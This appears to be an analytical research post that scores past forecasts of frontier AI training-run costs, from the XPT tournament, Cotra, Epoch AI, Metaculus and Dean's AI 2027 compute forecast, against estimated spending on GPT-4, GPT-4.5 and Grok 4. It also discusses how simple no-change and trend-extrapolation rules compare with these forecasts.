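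The discussion changed few minds. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the gap. Disagreement about the next few years probably wasn't either. Learning the answer to one of the best questions the participants found, whether evaluators would discover certain dangerous abilities in AI by 2030, would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

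Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to more general habits of thought. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps were useful for forecasting. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, but it also used a different part of history as its reference class. When more intelligent species arrived in the past, as humans did on most continents, less intelligent ones often died out.

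Cotra's case for $100 billion in spending in 2040 requires that companies see a chance to build a transformative system, can raise the money, and choose to put much of it into one training run. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before it, all three have a 34% chance of happening. A sceptic is right to discount the argument, and people often overlook how quickly the probability falls as steps are added.

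But the discount does not justify forecasting almost no growth. Even if Cotra's argument fails, spending could continue on its recent trend for some years. Extending a trend requires no theory about transformative AI, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a simple extrapolation beat individual participants across the tournament's first 38 resolved questions. "The world usually changes slowly" is a base rate for the world as a whole, but training budgets had been growing much faster than the world economy for a decade. The superforecasters' forecast of 6% a year after 2030 was also slower than the growth of American railroad track before the crash of 1873.

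The sceptics in the 2023 project said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. A forecaster who waits for similar evidence about training costs will react late, because outsiders learn about a large run long after the developer pays for it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than two months before the tournament closed, but did not release it until March 2023, so a forecaster who relied only on completed, public runs was using an outdated record.

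## How the forecasts compare with what was spent

The XPT's participants, Cotra and Epoch AI all predicted training costs, and we can now partly check their predictions. The developers of the record-setting runs have not said what those runs cost, so we have to rely on estimates.

The table gives the best public estimates of training costs since 2022. Most come from Epoch AI's list of models, which gives costs in 2023 dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest cost on that list over time. In July 2026 the highest cost was still roughly ten times GPT-4's, so no later model had clearly cost more than Grok 4.

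| Released | Run | Cost | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Highest on the list | $5 million | Amortized | Epoch AI's list |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $40 million | Amortized | Epoch AI's list |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | about $80 million | Rental | Twice the amortized cost, the average ratio that Cottier and colleagues found |
| 2024 | Highest on the list | $50 million | Amortized | Epoch AI's list |
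| Early 2025 | GPT-4.5 | $130 million to $1.2 billion | Rental | Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and prices |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | $490 million | Rental and amortized | Epoch AI |
| 2026, to July | No higher estimate | $490 million still the record | Amortized | Poleg |

Epoch AI calculated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways. One multiplied 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The other added the value the chips lost during the run to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Both gave $490 million, but the estimates are not fully independent because they rely on the same number of chip hours. Epoch AI inferred that number from xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague.

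For GPT-4, renting would have cost about twice the amortized cost, while for Grok 4 the two are equal. Cost growth between the two models therefore depends on how cost is defined. Amortized cost rose twelvefold, or 2.9x a year, and rental cost rose sixfold, or 2.2x a year.

The dates are uncertain too. Dating models by when they were trained puts GPT-4 in 2022 and raises that year's record from $5 million to $40 million. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 but probably did most of the training in 2024. The top of GPT-4.5's cost range is unlikely, because Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of all the models OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 cost about $480 million in total.

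Some leading models cost far less to train than the record. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) reposted.

The 2026 entry is probably out of date. Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, but it puts Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. If 7% of that went to final training runs, the same share as at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic spent about $700 million on them in three months. That could cover several runs, but it would be surprising if no developer had yet spent more than $490 million on one.

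### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Prediction | Against amortized cost | Against rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2024 | $35 million | 1.4 times too low | 2.9 times too low |
| XPT experts, 2024 | $60 million | 1.2 times too high | 1.7 times too low |
| Cotra, 2025 | $1 billion | 2 times too high | 2 times too high |
| Hadshar, 2025 | $650 million | 1.3 times too high | 1.3 times too high |
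| Epoch AI, by 2027 | Over $1 billion | Still open | Still open |

(The rental column assumes that renting the 2024 record run would have cost twice its amortized $50 million.)

The superforecasters' median for 2024 was too low under either definition. It already looked too low when Hadshar compared the forecasts in July 2023, because Epoch AI then estimated that the most expensive run had cost about $60 million. The size of the error is less clear. A cost of $50 million is within the superforecasters' range, whose 95th percentile was $70 million, but the $100 million rental cost is above it. If GPT-4.5 counts as a 2024 experiment, even the lowest estimate of its cost, $130 million, is nearly four times the median.

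The experts' median forecast of $60 million was slightly above the amortized cost but below the rental cost, so whether it was too high or too low depends on how cost is defined.

The tournament's forecasts for later years have done much worse. Grok 4's estimated cost is higher than the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2030, $250 million, and their median for 2050, about $300 million. The estimate would have to be nearly double the true cost for Grok 4 to have cost less than $250 million, which is possible given the uncertainty about xAI's chip-hours. But even at 0.3 times the estimate, the low end of Cottier and colleagues' usual interval, Grok 4 would have cost $147 million, well above the 2030 median of $100 million.

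Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was much closer. She forecast in 2020 dollars, and Grok 4 cost about $400 million in 2020 dollars, so her forecast was closer to 2.5 times the actual cost than to 2 times. Her conservative forecast of $300 million was closer still. In 2022 she said a billion-dollar run had become less likely, which was an adjustment in the right direction, but she didn't give a new figure to compare with the outcome.

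Cotra's forecast looks more or less accurate depending on how cost is defined. If xAI's experiments used as much computation relative to the final run as those in the projects Cottier and colleagues studied, computing for the whole Grok 4 project cost about $1.1 billion, almost exactly her figure. Her figure is too low if cost means the purchase price of the chips. Training Grok 4 in about 100 days would take 100,000 H100s, which would cost $3 billion even at the price of the older A100. But Cotra was forecasting the computing cost of a single run, and she expected the largest run to be unreleased. If a secret run in 2025 cost at least twice as much as Grok 4's, her forecast was about right or too low.

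In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. The cost of the largest run has to grow 1.6x a year from Grok 4's $490 million to pass $1 billion by the start of 2027, or 1.3x a year to pass it by the end. Measured by the purchase price of the hardware, the largest runs passed $1 billion before 2027, since GPT-4's hardware already cost $800 million.

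The growth rate behind this projection, which came from models released up to 2023, has held up well. Growth of 2.4x a year from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $310 million for July 2025, and Grok 4's estimated cost is 1.6 times that.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus faced the same problem of definition. In June 2023 Metaculus opened *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, a question about the cost in several different years. For the first of those years, the middle half of the forecasts ran from $60 million to $214 million, with a median of $128 million. Metaculus recorded the answer as $178 million, which is within that range, but the record on Epoch AI's current list was $40 million in 2023 and $50 million in 2024, both below it.

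### Two simple rules

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of the 38 of 172 XPT questions that had known answers by then. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

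The institute says in its summary that the 38 questions included AI benchmarks and "other AI progress indicators", but not whether they included Question 46, on the largest AI experiment. The study is therefore evidence about the forecasters in general but not necessarily about their spending forecasts.

The forecasters underestimated change in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. On four AI questions, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So a general habit of expecting too little change does not seem to explain the low spending forecasts.

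According to the institute, the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. If a quantity grows 2% a year, assuming no change and extending the trend give forecasts that differ by only 4% after two years, so both can be accurate. For training costs growing 2.4x a year, the two forecasts differ nearly sixfold after two years and more than a thousandfold after eight, so a forecaster advised to trust simple rules must still decide which one to use.

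The record costs from 2016 to 2025 show how much the choice of rule depends on the forecast horizon. Suppose a forecaster had used each rule every year, with 2.4x as the trend.

| Horizon | Typical error, no change | Typical error, 2.4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.4-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Five years | 28-fold | 3.4-fold |

(These are averages on a logarithmic scale.)

Over one year, the two rules perform equally well. The no-change rule is within 25% of the right answer in five years out of nine, because the record often doesn't change, but it misses the jumps of 2019, 2023 and 2025 badly. The trend rule is rarely that close, but it is also rarely very far off. Over five years the jumps accumulate, and the trend rule is clearly better. This comparison makes the trend rule look more accurate than it would have been in practice, since nobody knew in 2016 that growth would average 2.4x.

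The superforecasters' median for 2024 was more accurate than the no-change rule. Some teams thought the largest runs cost about $10 million in 2022, and repeating that number for 2024 would have given a forecast one-fifth of the actual amortized cost. But the superforecasters expected growth to slow to about 6% a year after 2030, which is close to the no-change rule at the horizon where that rule has done worst.

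### Forecasts still open

The remaining Metaculus forecasts provide little information about very large increases. At one point, the medians for the next three dates on the question, which runs to the end of 2030, were $379 million, $873 million and about $1 billion. The question's scale groups all amounts above $1 billion together, so it doesn't distinguish a forecast of $2 billion from one of $100 billion.

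Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030 are much higher, but they are for hardware. Fortune (2024) reported a median projection of $140 billion, which Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, called "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". A year later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) set out three scenarios for the purchase price of the cluster used for the largest training run. The median scenario assumes the price keeps growing about 3x a year and reaches $200 billion, the same figure as in *AI in 2030*. Epoch AI lowered its initial median and aggressive scenarios after finding that all the projected runs together would need an unreasonable amount of power.

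The next table converts these scenarios to amortized cost, assuming that a 100-day run uses up 9% of the cluster's value.

| Scenario for 2030 | Purchase price | Amortized cost of the run | Growth from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: disappointing AI progress | $30 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.4x a year |
| Median: the trend continues | $200 billion | $18 billion | 2.1x a year |
| Aggressive: investors expect widespread automation | $1 trillion | $90 billion | 2.8x a year |

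Even the conservative scenario implies a run 27 times as expensive as the superforecasters' median for 2030.

The most detailed open forecast is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research. Dean expected the leading company's computing capacity to grow 3.4x a year, and its spending to grow more slowly, about 2.4x a year, because chips would become cheaper. Dean also wrote that OpenAI's compute spending had risen 11x to 22x a year from 2022 to 2024, but that was the total increase over the two years. The yearly rate was 3.3x to 4.6x. The 2.4x forecast does not depend on this error.

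Dean's forecasts of spending and of training runs have fared very differently so far.

| | Dean's projection | Known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's compute bill, 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | Over $15 billion expected (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute bill, 2026 | $30–40 billion | About $50 billion committed (OpenAI) |
| Largest run by May 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, July 2025) |
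| Largest run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Still 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026 |

The bills are at or above the projection, while the largest known run is an eighth of the projected size. Developers may have trained much larger models without disclosing the computation, or Dean may have overestimated how much of the bill would go to large runs. He assumed that training took 40% of OpenAI's computing in 2024, but Epoch AI later estimated that the final runs of released models made up 7% of the bill. By his figures, the run due in February 2026 would have used about 650,000 H100-equivalents for eight months and cost roughly $3 billion to $5 billion. The next run he projected, due in March 2027, would use 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

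Another open question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), asks whether a model published by 31 May 2027 will have used at least 10²⁷ FLOP in training. Developers' statements take priority over Epoch AI's estimates in deciding the answer. A run that size would cost about $1 billion at Grok 4's price per FLOP but only about $465 million if performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49x a year, so a yes would not show that anyone had spent $1 billion.

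The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The published highlights of its November–December 2025 survey include no forecast of training costs. The closest forecast is for the world's very large data centres. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the experts' median as 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, and the superforecasters' as 86. The experts' figure implies growth of 1.17x a year. Bazir reports that the panel also expects private AI funding to double between 2024 and 2030, which is only 1.12x a year. Neither forecast rules out fast growth in the largest training run, since one run can take a growing share of the total.

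### How much one history can prove

The XPT's 2024 and 2030 forecasts failed for the same reason. The participants did not know that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, so they started from too low a level, and forecasts that start too low tend to be too low in every later year.

How accurate Cotra's forecasts look depends heavily on the year. On Epoch AI's list, the record cost of a training run was $4 million in both 2020 and 2021, while her guesses for those years were at least $20 million and $80 million. Compared with public runs, her approach gave a figure 20 times too high for 2021 and about twice too high for 2025.

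Much of that recovery depends on one company's model, xAI's Grok 4. Without it, the record on the list for 2025 would be about $50 million. Cotra's forecast would again have been 20 times too high, and the superforecasters' $35 million would look like a good forecast even a year after the date it was meant for.

A rough calculation shows how much the comparison depends on one model, xAI's Grok 4. Suppose one method predicts growth of 2.4x a year and another predicts 8.6% a year, and yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.43 orders of magnitude (OOM), as in the record since 2016. Starting from $5 million in 2022, the first method predicts a rise of 1.14 OOM by 2025 and the second a rise of 0.11 OOM. The actual rise was 2 OOM, which is about 13 times as likely under the first method as under the second. Without Grok 4, the rise would have been 1 OOM, which is only twice as likely under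 the first method. Someone who initially thought the second method three times as plausible as the first should now give the first a probability of about 81%, compared with 40% without Grok 4.

A forecast can also be accurate because its errors cancel. In 2020 Cotra expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. With her $1 billion budget, that gives a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶. But her estimate of the cost was about twice too high, and her estimate of computation per dollar was 2.5 times too low. In 2022 she raised the second estimate to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, partly because large companies pay much less for chips than she had assumed. The correction was sensible, but with the same budget it implies a run nearly eight times the size of Grok 4's.

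Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says Cotra came close on companies' willingness to spend and more or less predicted the boom in data centres. It says her main error was in algorithmic progress, which made training about 3x more efficient each year instead of the 1.3x she expected. Although her spending forecast was close, the retrospective considers her date for transformative AI about twenty years too late.

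The retrospective's praise for Cotra's spending forecast applies mainly to the years before 2025. She expected growth to slow to about 1.4x a year after that. The known record has not changed since July 2025, so it can't yet show whether she was right.
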